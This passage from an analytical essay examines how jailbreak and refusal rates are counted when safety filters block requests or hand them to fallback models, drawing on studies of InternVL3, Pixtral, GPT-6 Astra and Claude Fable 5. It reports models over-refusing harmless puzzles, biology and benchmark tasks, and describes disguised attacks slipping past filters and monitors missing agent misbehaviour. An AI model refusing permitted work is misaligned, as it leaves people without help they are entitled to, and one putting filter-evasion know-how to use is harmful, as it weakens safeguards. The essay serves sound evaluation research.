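| InternVL3, disguise A | 28 | 48% | 67% | 57% |
| Pixtral, disguise A | 28 | 44% | 61% | 60% |
| InternVL3, disguise B | 30 | 25% | 36% | 39% |
| Pixtral, disguise B | 30 | 31% | 44% | 51% |

The filter blocked 81 of 100 plain requests for each model. InternVL3 produced 5 harmful answers with the filter and 5 without it, so it would probably have refused nearly all of the blocked requests. Its generated-response rate of 26% is about five times its filter-off rate of 5%. Pixtral produced 9 harmful answers with the filter and 45 without it, so it would have answered roughly 36 of the 81 blocked requests. Its generated-response rate is close to its filter-off rate, and its all-attempts rate is far lower. Someone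 who saw only the filtered runs could not tell whether a model would have refused or answered the blocked requests.

Disguise B reverses the pattern in the invented example. The filter-off rate is higher than the generated-response rate for both models, so the filter had mostly stopped requests that the models were unusually likely to answer. The gap for InternVL3 is only three points, which is weak evidence by itself because Zhang and colleagues report that success rates could drift by up to 10 points between rounds of testing. But when they repeated the tests, the filter-off rate was again higher, and by more. It was 40% for InternVL3, compared with a generated-response rate of 31%, and 53% for Pixtral, compared with 35%. In the Pixtral repeat, the filter blocked 29 requests and the model answered 25, so the upper bound, which counts every blocked request as answered, was 54%, one point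 above the filter-off rate.

A tester could assume that the model would answer blocked requests no more often than the ones that got through, on the grounds that blocked requests are more obviously harmful. The results for disguise B show that this assumption can fail, so a tester who makes it needs evidence for the particular filter, model and attack. It may well hold for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose filter-off rate would then lie between 21.5% and 26.6%, safely below Gemini's. Manski recommends exploring assumptions of this kind, which are stronger than assuming nothing about the missing cases and weaker than assuming that they resemble the rest.

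An equation in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* makes the condition exact. It gives the chance that a request gets past two safeguards that judge the same input. If the filter is one safeguard and the model's own training is the other, rearranging the equation gives:

generated-response rate − filter-off rate = ρ × √( m(1 − m) × b/(N − b) )

Here m is the filter-off rate and ρ is the correlation between the filter letting a request through and the model answering it. The two rates are equal only if ρ is zero, except in trivial cases, such as when the filter blocks nothing. In the invented example, a ρ of 0.07 turns 9% into 10%. In the plain-text tests, ρ is about 0.47 for InternVL3 and 0.02 for Pixtral, and for disguise B it is negative. The square root also grows with the blocked share, so a weak correlation can produce a large error when the filter blocks most requests.

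There are good reasons to expect some correlation. Disguising a request can help it past both the filter and the model. *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 filter models, found that they were worse at detecting harmful requests that were encoded to hide their meaning. Some requests are also easier than others to get past any safeguard. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* compared which requests got past different safeguards and found that 71% of the overlap was explained by how hard it was to get an unprotected model to answer each request. That estimate excludes pairs of safeguards that included the separate filter model, so it is only indirect evidence about filters.

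Even a measured filter-off rate may differ from how often attackers would succeed if the company removed the filter, because it comes from a fixed list of requests written with the filter in place. A disguise that fools a filter may also confuse the model, and an attacker who knew the filter was off could drop the disguise and perhaps do better.

### When leaving attempts out does no harm

Leaving out dropped attempts does not bias a rate if the reason they dropped out is unrelated to how they would have ended. Statisticians call such data missing at random. Suppose the invented example has no filter, but a faulty server loses 200 of the 1,000 requests regardless of what they contain. On average, it would lose 18 of the 90 requests that the model would have answered. The tester would then see 72 successes in 800 responses, or 9%, which is the model's true rate. Counting the lost requests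 as failed attacks would give 7.2%, which is too low.

Testers should usually treat technical errors differently from blocks. In *EnigmaForge*, the model Kimi K3 lost 157 of its 600 attempts to connection failures. If those failures were random, leaving them out makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it. They may not have been entirely random, because long answers have more time to fail, and in a jailbreak test detailed answers are often long. Manski argues that the missing-at-random assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. Testers can avoid this assumption by rerunning the lost requests.

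The choice also matters little when very few attempts drop out, whatever the reason, because the bounds are only b/N apart. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) studies how models combine pieces of evidence. During the study, OpenAI rejected four requests to its gpt-6-luna model as possible violations of its usage policy. The study's rules did not count these as attempts. On 29 October 2026 the researchers changed the rule so that any later rejections would count as refusals. They also resent each of the four requests once, and all four got valid answers. Counting the original rejections as refusals would have misjudged the model in all four cases, but four requests could hardly change the results of a large study, whereas the 93 blocks in BioDisclose could change GPT-5.6 Sol's rate by 19 points.

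A filter never drops requests at random, because it blocks them based on their content. A filter that ignored content would have to block a fifth of harmless requests to block a fifth of harmful ones, and nobody would want to use it. The content that triggers the filter also affects how the model would respond. The two effects can cancel out, as they nearly did for Pixtral on plain requests, but a tester can't know that without turning the filter off.

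The wording of a request alone can skew the sample. *EnigmaForge* presented its problems in prose and in a formal style, and Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 formal versions but accepted some of the prose versions. Leaving out the refused attempts would give Opus 5 a score based only on prose, and a leaderboard would compare it with models that had answered both kinds.

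## Whether blocked requests belong in a jailbreak rate

If a filter stops a jailbreak before it reaches the model, a tester can count the attempt as a failed attack or leave it out of the rate. Zhu and colleagues counted GPT-5.6 Sol's 93 blocked requests as refusals in BioDisclose. The argument for each choice relies on premises that hold only some of the time.

### Counting a block as a failed attack

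A jailbreak does harm only if an answer reaches the attacker, and a blocked request yields no answer. A tester who wants to know how often attacks work should therefore count a blocked request as a failed attack.

The premise about harm is mostly sound, but a block can come too late. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that some of the filters around the model act while it is responding. They read the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works, and pause the text if these suggest harmful content. A separate check then decides whether to block the rest, but the user already has any text sent before the pause. The problem is worse for agents, which take actions as well as write. OpenAI warns that its monitor for agents that exceed their instructions can miss bad behaviour or step in after the harm. A tester therefore has to check what got out before the block.

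The premise that a blocked request yields no answer holds only for the filter's settings on the day of the test, and companies change those settings. (With a fallback, the user does get an answer, but from another model.) The filter that Cognetti and Krishnamachari tested gives each request a score between 0 and 1 and blocks it if the score reaches a threshold. At the threshold of 0.50 used for the results given earlier, the system answered 2.4% of harmful requests and left 10.8% of harmless ones unanswered. Raising the threshold to 0.765, with the same model and requests, nearly doubled the all-attempts rate to 4.6% and reduced the share of harmless requests left unanswered to 4.0%.

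A company whose customers complain about over-refusal has a good reason to make that kind of change. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the model's release, OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted and planned to keep adjusting them, so an all-attempts rate from launch week may soon be out of date.

Companies also relax their safeguards for vetted customers, such as the people who defend computer systems in OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme. OpenAI reports that when Astra was tested on writing proof-of-concept exploits (programs that demonstrate a security flaw), it completed 2.4% of the tasks under the standard settings and 92% under Daybreak Blue. These were tests of useful defensive work, not jailbreaks, and the standard safeguards include the model's own refusals as well as its filters. Still, a rate measured under the standard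 settings would be a poor guide to what a Daybreak customer can get.

A company that publishes a model for download can't make anyone run a filter with it. Zhang and colleagues tested one such model, Pixtral, on 100 plainly worded requests. It gave harmful answers to none of them with the filter WildGuard in front of it, and to 45 without a filter, as anyone who downloads it can run it.

Counting blocks as failed attacks also rewards a filter for blocking too much. A filter that blocked every request would reduce the attack success rate to 0%. WildGuard blocked all 100 plain harmful requests, but it also blocked 78 of 100 harmless questions chosen because they look dangerous, and 13 of 100 ordinary ones. Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 of the harmful requests, 10 of the dangerous-looking questions and 1 of the ordinary ones. WildGuard looks better on harmful requests alone, but many users would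 prefer Llama Guard 3. Zhang and colleagues rightly conclude that an attack success rate can't be interpreted without the share of harmless requests blocked.

A blocked request is still not a successful attack, but these objections mean that the resulting rate describes only one product, with one filter setting, for one group of customers.

### Leaving blocks out

Testers who exclude blocked requests want the jailbreak rate to describe the model, and a request stopped by a filter doesn't test the model. On this view, a blocked request should not count as a refusal by the model, just as a request lost to a server failure would not.

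One weakness is that "the model" is less clearly defined than the argument assumes. OpenAI uses activation classifiers that read the model's internal state, and it trains and tunes them separately for each model because activation patterns differ. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google has put similar classifiers, called probes, into the public version of Gemini. Such a probe is somewhere between a filter and a part of the model. OpenAI also trained Astra with a stricter refusal boundary that it can switch on for accounts it considers risky, so even a rate for Astra without any filters would depend on which boundary was in force.

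A blocked request leaves the model untested only if the block comes before the model responds. If a filter stops a response that the model has already written, the model was tested, but the tester doesn't have the result. Not every stopped response is harmful. One of the filters that Cognetti and Krishnamachari tried stopped 13 responses. One of the researchers read all 13 and found that 7 were harmful and 6 were safe.

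More importantly, the conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true, because the requests that get past a filter are not a fair sample of the tester's list. When tested on plain requests, WildGuard let none through, so a rate based only on generated responses would be zero divided by zero. A tester who left out blocked requests would have nothing to report about Pixtral or InternVL3, although the two models behave very differently without the filter. If blocked requests provide no information about the model, the remedy is to run them with the filter off.

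As the previous section's equation shows, excluding blocked requests would give the filter-off rate if the filter's decisions were independent of the model's. OpenAI aims for something like this independence by training Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate our safeguards", so that a request that gets past one is no more likely to get past the other. Separate training is unlikely to remove the correlation entirely, since some requests are hard for any safeguard to recognise.

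### Who produced the refusals

Reports that count requests blocked by a filter as failed attacks often add them to the model's own refusals and give only the total. Zhang and colleagues separated the two and found that the filter's share of the refusals was 0%, 41 to 45%, or 99%, depending on what the testers and attackers let it read.

The method works because a filter that blocks a request sends a fixed message and never passes the request to the model, so no reply can be both a block and a refusal by the model. The researchers counted the replies that exactly matched the fixed message, then used a judge to count refusals among the rest. They required an exact match because a search for similar wording would have counted some of the model's own refusals as blocks.

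Separating blocks from refusals takes almost no extra work, since testers normally store every response and can sort them later without querying the model again. Sorting requires knowing the filter's message. Anyone running their own filter knows it, but the task is harder for outsiders. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Hackett and Garraghan, who used error codes, timing and writing style to tell blocks from refusals. They scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only after probing each system.

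The main comparison used WildGuard in front of InternVL3 and Pixtral, with 100 requests for each combination of model and setting:

| What the filter could read | Blocks | Refusals by the model | Filter's share | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the harmful content | 0 | 91 and 36 | 0% | 7% and 59% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% | 25–48% |
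| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% | 1% |

In the top row, the harmful content was in a part of the input that WildGuard does not read, so every refusal came from the model. InternVL3 refused far more often than Pixtral. A report that gave only the total would show 91 refusals out of 100 for the "protected" InternVL3 system, without showing that the filter contributed none of them.

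The bottom row could not happen in a real product, because the testers gave the filter the original request, which an attacker would have disguised. Zhang and colleagues included this setting because testing software can produce it by accident. A test record may hold both the original and disguised requests, and a programmer can easily connect the filter to the wrong one. They found this hazard when they reviewed other people's code, but they found no published result that it had inflated. Counting blocks is fair only if the filter receives the same input it would receive in use. If this mistake did occur, an all-attempts rate of 1% would count 98 blocks as failed attacks, even though a real filter would not have made most of them.

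The researchers thought of this analysis after collecting their first data, which makes it easier to find a pattern that isn't there. So they wrote down their predictions and tested them on 20 more sets of requests, and the predictions held.

In the same study, Anthropic's filter, which was separate from the study's own software, returned empty responses to between 82% and 93% of the prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one attack format. The judge counted these as refusals, and the attack success rate was 0%. With another format and no added defence, the same model gave harmful answers to 47% of prompts. The test can't show whether Claude had learned to resist the first format, because without the filter the attack could have succeeded on anywhere from 0% to 82% or more of those prompts. Zhang and colleagues attributed the result to the provider's filter and left it out of their analysis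 of how well the defences worked.

### Refusals produced and harm prevented

A filter's share of the refusals does not measure how much harm it prevented. WildGuard accounted for all the refusals of plain requests for both models, but it prevented 45 harmful answers from Pixtral and only 5 from InternVL3.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari provide enough detail to calculate this exactly for another system. They sorted each of their 970 prompts into one of four outcomes: the system answered, the model refused, the filter blocked the request, or the filter blocked the response. No prompt could have two outcomes. They tried three set-ups, and these are the results for the 720 harmful requests:

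| Set-up | Request blocked | Model refused | Response blocked | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 193 | 0 | 527 |
| Filter on requests | 698 | 5 | 0 | 17 |
| Filter on requests, with some responses checked | 661 | 12 | 7 | 40 |

The researchers generated and stored one model response to each prompt, then worked out what each set-up would have done with it. The stored responses show that, without the filter, the model would have answered 510 of the 698 requests blocked in the second set-up and refused the other 188. The filter produced over 99% of the refusals and blocks combined, but 27% of its blocks made no difference to whether the user got an answer.

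The third set-up blocks requests with very high scores and passes those with low scores straight to the model. For scores in between, the model writes a response and the filter checks it. A tester can defend several rates from the same results. The system answered 40 of 720 harmful requests, or 5.6%. The model received only 59 of them, so the generated-response rate is 40 out of 59, or 67.8%. Counting the 7 responses that the model wrote but the filter stopped raises this rate to 47 out of 59, or 79.7%. The filter-off rate is still 73.2%.

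Checking some responses also changed where over-refusals came from. In the third set-up, 10 of 250 harmless requests were counted as unanswered, compared with 27 when the filter checked only requests. Of those 10, the filter blocked one request before the model could answer and six after checking the response. The search for refusal phrases counted the other three as refusals by the model, but one of them was a harmless answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties.

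The four outcomes are a good way to record results because a reader can calculate any of these rates from them. They measure harm less well because an answer is not always harmful. Zhang and colleagues used separate judges for harm and refusal, and 259 of 5,000 responses (5.2%) counted as both harmful and refusals. In those cases the model typically refused and then partly answered. Subtracting refusals and blocks from the total therefore does not always give the number of harmful answers.

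### What OpenAI, Google and xAI report

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Astra "still complied with 8.5% of requests". The 8.5% figure describes Astra as people use it only if OpenAI's filters were running during the tests.

According to the system card, dated two days later, the company attacked the main model directly, without the safeguards it uses in production, and the results cover only one layer of its defences. The 91.5% therefore comes from a test with the filters off, with no blocked requests to count or leave out. The 8.5% is the share of attacks that got past the model's own training. Fewer should get past the finished product, because the filters can stop some of them, but the figure doesn't show how many fewer.

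GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59% (95% confidence interval 53.9–64.1%) and Astra scored 91.5% (88.4–94.4%), a difference much too large to be chance. But OpenAI used other AI models to write the attacks and instructed them to get past earlier GPT models, and it warns that the older models score low partly for this reason. To check that Astra had not simply learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that it had not used to produce training data.

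The system card also contains a result with the safeguards on. SecureBio tested whether Astra would refuse harmful biology requests, and counted both full blocks and replies that its judges thought did not really answer. The results look odd beside OpenAI's own tests:

| Test | Filters | GPT-5.6 Sol refused | GPT-6 Astra refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber jailbreaks | Off | 59.0% | 91.5% |
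| OpenAI's "high risk" biology jailbreaks | Off | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| SecureBio's harmful biology requests | On | 66.2% | 82.9% |

Subtracting one biology row from the other doesn't show how much the filters add to the refusal rate, because the two tests used different requests and different rules for what counts as a refusal. The subtraction would suggest that filters raise GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal rate by 60 points and lower Astra's by 14, which is implausible. Measuring the filters' effect would require running the same requests with the filters on and off.

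The card contains a second 8.5% figure, which someone could mistakenly cite as confirmation of the first. The security company Gray Swan tested whether instructions hidden in web pages and files could take control of Astra, and estimated an attack success rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts per scenario. That test used a version of Astra with safeguards enabled and measured a different kind of attack.

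For jailbreaks on the whole system, OpenAI mostly describes its findings and gives no single success rate. Known cyber jailbreaks produced no qualifying exploits on its benchmark. Four private testing organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, which required the attack to leave the model's abilities usable. But OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the system to help with exploits, and it added mitigations.

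OpenAI runs many of its safety tests without filters because it wants the model's underlying behaviour to meet its standard. This also gives a higher attack success rate than testing with filters, since every blocked attack would have lowered the rate. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) likewise describes a refusal test of "the underlying model", using single requests that violate xAI's policy, in several languages. At least two large developers therefore publish figures for the model itself, and readers who take those figures as product safety rates will usually underestimate how safe the products are.

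Google's figures are harder to use. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives automated safety test results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a predecessor of Gemini 4, as changes from Gemini 3.0 Pro. The change on the main text test was +0.10%. Without the starting rate, a reader can't compare Gemini 3.1 Pro with Astra's 91.5%, whichever attempts Google counted. A tenth of a point is also a much larger relative change when the failure rate is 0.2% than when it is 20%.

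### The question each rate answers

The all-attempts rate shows how often attacks on a product succeed. Blocked requests belong in it as failed attacks, provided that the tester checks what reached the user before the block and gives the filter only what it would normally see. Customers deciding whether to buy the product need this rate as much as the company releasing it. The rate is a poor way to compare models, because their filters may differ even within one company. For example, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have the safeguards that OpenAI built for the GPT-5.6 models, while Astra has newer ones.

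The filter-off rate shows how the model behaves with no other safeguards in place. It matters most for downloadable models, for customers with relaxed filters, and for anyone worried that attackers will get past the filter. It does not show how often the public can get harmful answers from a filtered product.

The generated-response rate measures how often the model answers the requests that its filter misses, a narrower question that neither argument mentions. Engineers who rely on the model as a second line of defence need to know this. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari filtered only requests, the model refused just 5 of the 22 harmful ones that got past, so it was a weak backup. But the rate depends on both the filter and the model, and would change if someone retuned the filter. A tester who wants to measure the model alone, and can't switch the filter off, should keep the blocked requests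 and report the upper and lower bounds from the previous section.

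## Refusal rates when requests are blocked or passed to another model

Filters that stop jailbreaks also stop harmless requests, and these blocks affect both the refusal rates and ability scores that testers publish. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, made counting harder because another model often answered the blocked request.

### What happened to a flagged request

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5 went to a few vetted partners and Fable 5 to everyone else. Fable 5 has extra filters for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers.

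The effect of a flag depended on how the user reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the app told the user. Software that used the model through Anthropic's API got a refusal unless the developer had switched on the fallback. Most testers used the API, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Some used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which passed flagged requests to Opus 4.8 but recorded the switch only in a separate log entry. A tester who read only the answers would have thought they all came from Fable 5.

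A fallback gives the user an answer, so it is not a refusal, but the answer doesn't come from Fable 5. Suppose a tester asks 100 harmless biology questions and the filter flags 40. Opus 4.8 answers 36 of those and refuses 4, while Fable 5 refuses 2 of the 60 it receives. Someone using the app gets no answer to 6 of the 100 questions, a refusal rate of 6%. A developer using the API without a fallback gets no answer to 42, a rate of 42%. A tester who leaves out the flagged questions gets a rate of 2 in 60, or 3.3%. Any of these rates could appear in a report as "Fable 5's refusal rate".

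For its first two days, Fable 5 also had a hidden safeguard that gave deliberately weakened answers to people who asked for help developing frontier AI. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes a passage saying that Anthropic's methods included changing the prompt and adjusting the model itself. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. Testers could not tell these answers from ordinary ones, so whichever denominator they chose, they would have counted them as Fable 5's best effort rather than as refusals or fallbacks. Anthropic replaced the safeguard with a visible fallback on 11 June.

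### Benchmark scores with and without the fallback

Most of the evidence on how testers count fallbacks comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models' abilities. The testing company Vals AI ran Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as a fallback because Fable 5 refused so many biology and cybersecurity questions (Vals AI, *Claude Fable 5*, 2026). It also published scores that count every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 ranked second with a score of 93.18% when the fallback was used, and 94th with 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.

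The two scores differ by 37.6 percentage points, which is the share of questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly after a flag. Another 6.8% of the questions got no correct answer, and any number of those could also have been flagged. The filter therefore flagged between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions, and Fable 5 was right on between 89% and 100% of those it answered itself.

The 93.18% falls inside that range, but it is weak evidence about Fable 5. Opus 4.8 alone seems to have scored 92.42% on the same test, according to Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). Replacing about two-fifths of Fable 5's answers with Opus 4.8's would therefore hardly change the total, so the total wouldn't show which model was better at science.

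Vals AI's overall score, the Vals Index, fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% when refusals counted as failures. The gap between the two counts is the share of tasks on which the fallback model succeeded after a flag. A small gap can mean that the filter flagged few tasks, or that it flagged many and the fallback model usually failed. The first explanation is more likely here, since Vals AI found that the fallback mainly affected four tests, including GPQA. But an average made up mostly of unflagged tasks is of little use to a chemist choosing a model.

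For Claude Fable 5.1, the September successor, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) also gives the number of tasks on which a fallback helped. That makes it possible to calculate a third score, for the tasks that Fable 5.1 handled alone:

| Test | Tasks with fallback help | Score with fallback | Those tasks as failures | Score on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 86.5% |
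| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 22.9% | 10.7% | 41.8% |

The counting method matters little on Terminal-Bench, where the model works through a command line, but on SRE Bench the highest score is about four times the lowest. The 41.8% score is 28 successes in 67 tasks, which may have been easier than the rest. With help from a fallback, the success rate was only 16.4%, either because the fallback models were weaker or because the filter flagged harder tasks.

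One way to tell is to score other models on the same subset of tasks, as the testers behind Agents' Last Exam did. This benchmark gives AI agents long tasks with checkable results. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports these pass rates:

| Model | Tasks Fable 5 completed itself | Tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 22.8% | 17.6% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.8% | not given | 24.0% |
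| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.8% | not given | not given |

GPT-5.5 did about as well on the tasks that Fable 5 completed itself as on the full list, so those tasks were probably not much easier. 22.8% is therefore a reasonable estimate of Fable 5's ability on this test, and its lead over Opus 4.8 looks real.

The same article puts the share of refused tasks at about 35%, which doesn't fit its other figures. If the filter had diverted 35% of tasks, the combined pass rate would have been 21.0%. The reported combined rate of 22.0% implies that the filter diverted about 15%. The testers may have used different rules for the two figures, for example by counting a task as refused if the filter flagged any of several runs.

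Artificial Analysis (2026), another testing company, published only scores that combined both models' answers. Fable 5 ranked first on its index with 64.9, with Opus 4.8 answering in roughly 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Fable 5 scored 53%, with 9% of questions passed to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 alone scored about 46%. If it did equally well on the questions passed to it, it contributed about 4 of the 53 points, and Fable 5 would still lead with 49% if those questions counted as failures. In the least favourable case, Opus 4.8 answered all of them correctly and Fable 5's own share was 44%. Fable 5's exact share can't be calculated because Artificial Analysis did not publish how many of those answers were correct.

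The ARC Prize Foundation published no verified score, and the tests it didn't run aren't counted in any denominator. Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation didn't want to hand over the private questions in its reasoning tests.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that switching off the filters would not solve the problem, because the score would describe a model the public can't use. It adds that a score with the filters on could become outdated, since Anthropic can adjust them at any time. The second point has good support. The data company Mercor retested Fable 5 after Anthropic withdrew and re-released it with added safeguards. Its score fell from 69.67% to 50.33% on software tasks that involve diagnosing faults from monitoring data, but only from 61.33% to 59.33% on tasks that involve connecting systems together. The first point is weaker,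 because Anthropic's vetted partners do use the model without those filters.

### Harmless puzzles and biology tasks

The story puzzles in *EnigmaForge* contain nothing dangerous, but Anthropic's filter blocked nearly all of Fable 5.1's attempts. The 14 puzzles Fable 5.1 answered included several of the hardest in the test.

Other Claude models also had many blocks. The last column below is calculated from the published averages, on the assumption that a dropped attempt scores zero:

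| Model | Blocked | Answered | Score over all 600 | Score on answered items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 600 | 0.680 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 155 | 445 | 0.669 | 0.90 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 206 | 393 | 0.625 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 176 | 424 | 0.573 | 0.81 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 585 | 14 | 0.023 | 0.91 to 1.00 |

Haiku 4.5, the smallest of these models, ranks first if blocks count as failures and last if they don't. The scores on answered items are not strictly comparable because each model answered a different set, but that is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0.68 against 0.95. *EnigmaForge* correctly labels the scores of heavily blocked models as lower bounds, but its main leaderboard still ranks models by those scores, so a reader who skips the explanation will conclude that Fable 5 is worse at puzzles than Haiku 4.5.

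A tester may not notice the blocks. In a small test by the software vendor MemClaw (2026), 4 of Fable 5's 80 answers came back empty, with a code that marks a successful request. The judges gave the empty answers about 1 out of 10, which left Fable 5 last in factual knowledge. Without those grades, it would have ranked first overall. MemClaw inferred that the empty answers were safety refusals, which fits how Anthropic's API reports blocks.

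A model's refusal rate can depend heavily on its harness, the program that gives it instructions and tools. LatchBio, a company that makes tools for biologists, tested Fable 5.1 in 10,552 attempts at biological tasks. On one set of spatial biology problems, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. With Opus 5, refusal rates were mostly higher in Claude Code than in Pi, so no simple correction for the harness would work.

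Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came partway through a task. In the median case, the model had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens (pieces of text). These attempts reached the model but have no final answer to grade. On one therapeutics benchmark, Fable 5.1 answered 7 of 100 tasks. LatchBio did not compare the remaining results numerically with Opus 5's, because the samples were small and the two models had attempted problems of different difficulty.

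### Two rules for refusals in security tests

Models often refuse tasks in tests of hacking ability, and researchers have handled these refusals in opposite ways. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, counted them as failures. They ran AI agents on Cybench, a set of 39 security challenges in which the agent must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. Each model tried every challenge three times, for 117 runs. They counted a failed run as refused if its last message contained a refusal phrase or if the log showed a filter block, so their refusal figures combine refusals by the model with blocks by a filter.

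| Model | Refused runs | Success rate over all runs | Success rate over other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 79.5% | 86.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 76.2% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 65.8% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 9.4% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 0% | none to score |

The last column, calculated from the published counts, reverses the order of the three GPT-5.6 models. Sol solved all 11 runs it didn't refuse, but that is a small sample and may have come from easy challenges. Fable 5 refused every run before taking any action, and Kassianik and colleagues warn that its 0% reflects the filter and does not show a lack of ability. If they had switched on the fallback, Opus 4.8 would have handled every run and "Fable 5" would probably have scored about 76%.

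On a second test, which asked agents to investigate attacks as a defender would, the same researchers recorded refusals in only 5 of Fable 5's 93 runs. On this test they counted a refusal at any point in a run, even if the agent later scored points for correct answers. Readers therefore can't subtract those five runs from the total to get a success rate that excludes refusals, as they can with the Cybench figures.

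*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, left clear refusals out of the score because it was meant to measure skill. The benchmark covers the stages of penetration testing, an authorised attack on a computer system to find its weaknesses. When a model clearly refused a task, the researchers sent the same request again. They found 6 refusals in 648 initial runs (0.93%) of the two stages that involve writing or repairing attack code.

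With so few refusals, either rule gives almost the same average. But three of the six refusals came from Claude 3.7, in the 36 runs where it had to write attack code. Its refusal rate on that task was 8.3%, so the choice of rule mattered more for Claude 3.7 than the overall figure suggests. Rerunning also works only if the model sometimes agrees. A tester who reran Fable 5's refused attempts on Cybench would probably have got more refusals and had nothing to score.

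As with jailbreak rates, the right way to count requests that are blocked or passed to another model depends on whether the study is about the product or the model behind it. In a test of hacking ability, counting refusals as failures can make a dangerous model look harmless.

Blocks can also distort a study that uses the filtered model as the judge. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label videos that TikTok had shown to test accounts of different ages. Gemini's safety filter refused about 1.1% of the inputs. Among videos whose search term indicated the type of content, the filter blocked about 4.8% of the nudity videos, 2.6% of the sexually suggestive ones and under 1% in every other category.

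Excluding the blocked videos therefore hides some of the content the audit was meant to find. Saffari and Pierri calculated worst-case bounds for the blocked and unreadable items. Their main rates moved by at most 1 to 3 points, and the ranking of the three countries they studied didn't change. The estimates by category are less certain, because the researchers could assign a category to only 23 of the 64 blocks in their main analysis.

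### Sessions, requests and users

At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic announced that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. Artificial Analysis compared this with its own tests, in which 8% of tasks involved one. Both figures can be true because a session is a whole conversation, while a benchmark task is often a single question, and difficult science questions are more common in benchmarks than in everyday use.

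Converting a share of sessions into a share of requests requires knowing how long the sessions are and what happens after a flag. Suppose 5 sessions in every 100 include a fallback. If every session has 20 requests and each affected session has one flagged request, then fallbacks make up 5 of 2,000 requests, or 0.25%. Now suppose the 95 unaffected sessions have 4 requests each and the 5 affected ones have 100 each. In each affected session, the filter flags the 21st request and Opus 4.8 answers everything from then on, which Anthropic's developer version of the fallback normally allows for about an hour. Opus 4.8 then answers 400 of 880 requests, or 45%.

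The share of users who see a fallback can be much higher than the share of sessions that have one. Someone who has 30 sessions a month, each with an independent 5% chance of a fallback, has a 79% chance of seeing at least one. Real users don't all face the same risk, however. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked", so a biologist could have seen a fallback in nearly every session while a novelist never saw one.

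Long tasks also have more chances to trigger the filter. On Terminal-Bench, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through, according to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the system card. That figure is a more useful warning than the 5% for a company that wants an agent to work unattended for hours.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that an update had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. By then, flagged requests went to Claude Opus 5. The 85% is a relative reduction, so we can't tell from it how many biology questions the filter still flags. If the old filter flagged 98 of 100, the new one would flag about 15. The share of all sessions with a fallback would fall by less than 85%. If biology had caused half of those sessions, and that half fell by 85%, the share would drop from 5% to about 2.9%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design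 still fell back, so many professional researchers may have noticed little improvement.

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gave the same 85% in September and said some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, which is another unit. If every affected session went from five interventions to two, interventions per session would fall by 60%, but the share of sessions with an intervention would stay the same.

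Outside tests of Fable 5.1 that month were less favourable. Vals AI found that refusals "remain frequent" on tasks close to biology and cybersecurity, and the filter blocked nearly three times as many *EnigmaForge* puzzles for Fable 5.1 as for Fable 5. Anthropic's figure can still be correct, but it describes only biology requests in the company's own products, so it can't support a general claim that the newer model interrupts people less.

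### What Anthropic's over-refusal rates cover

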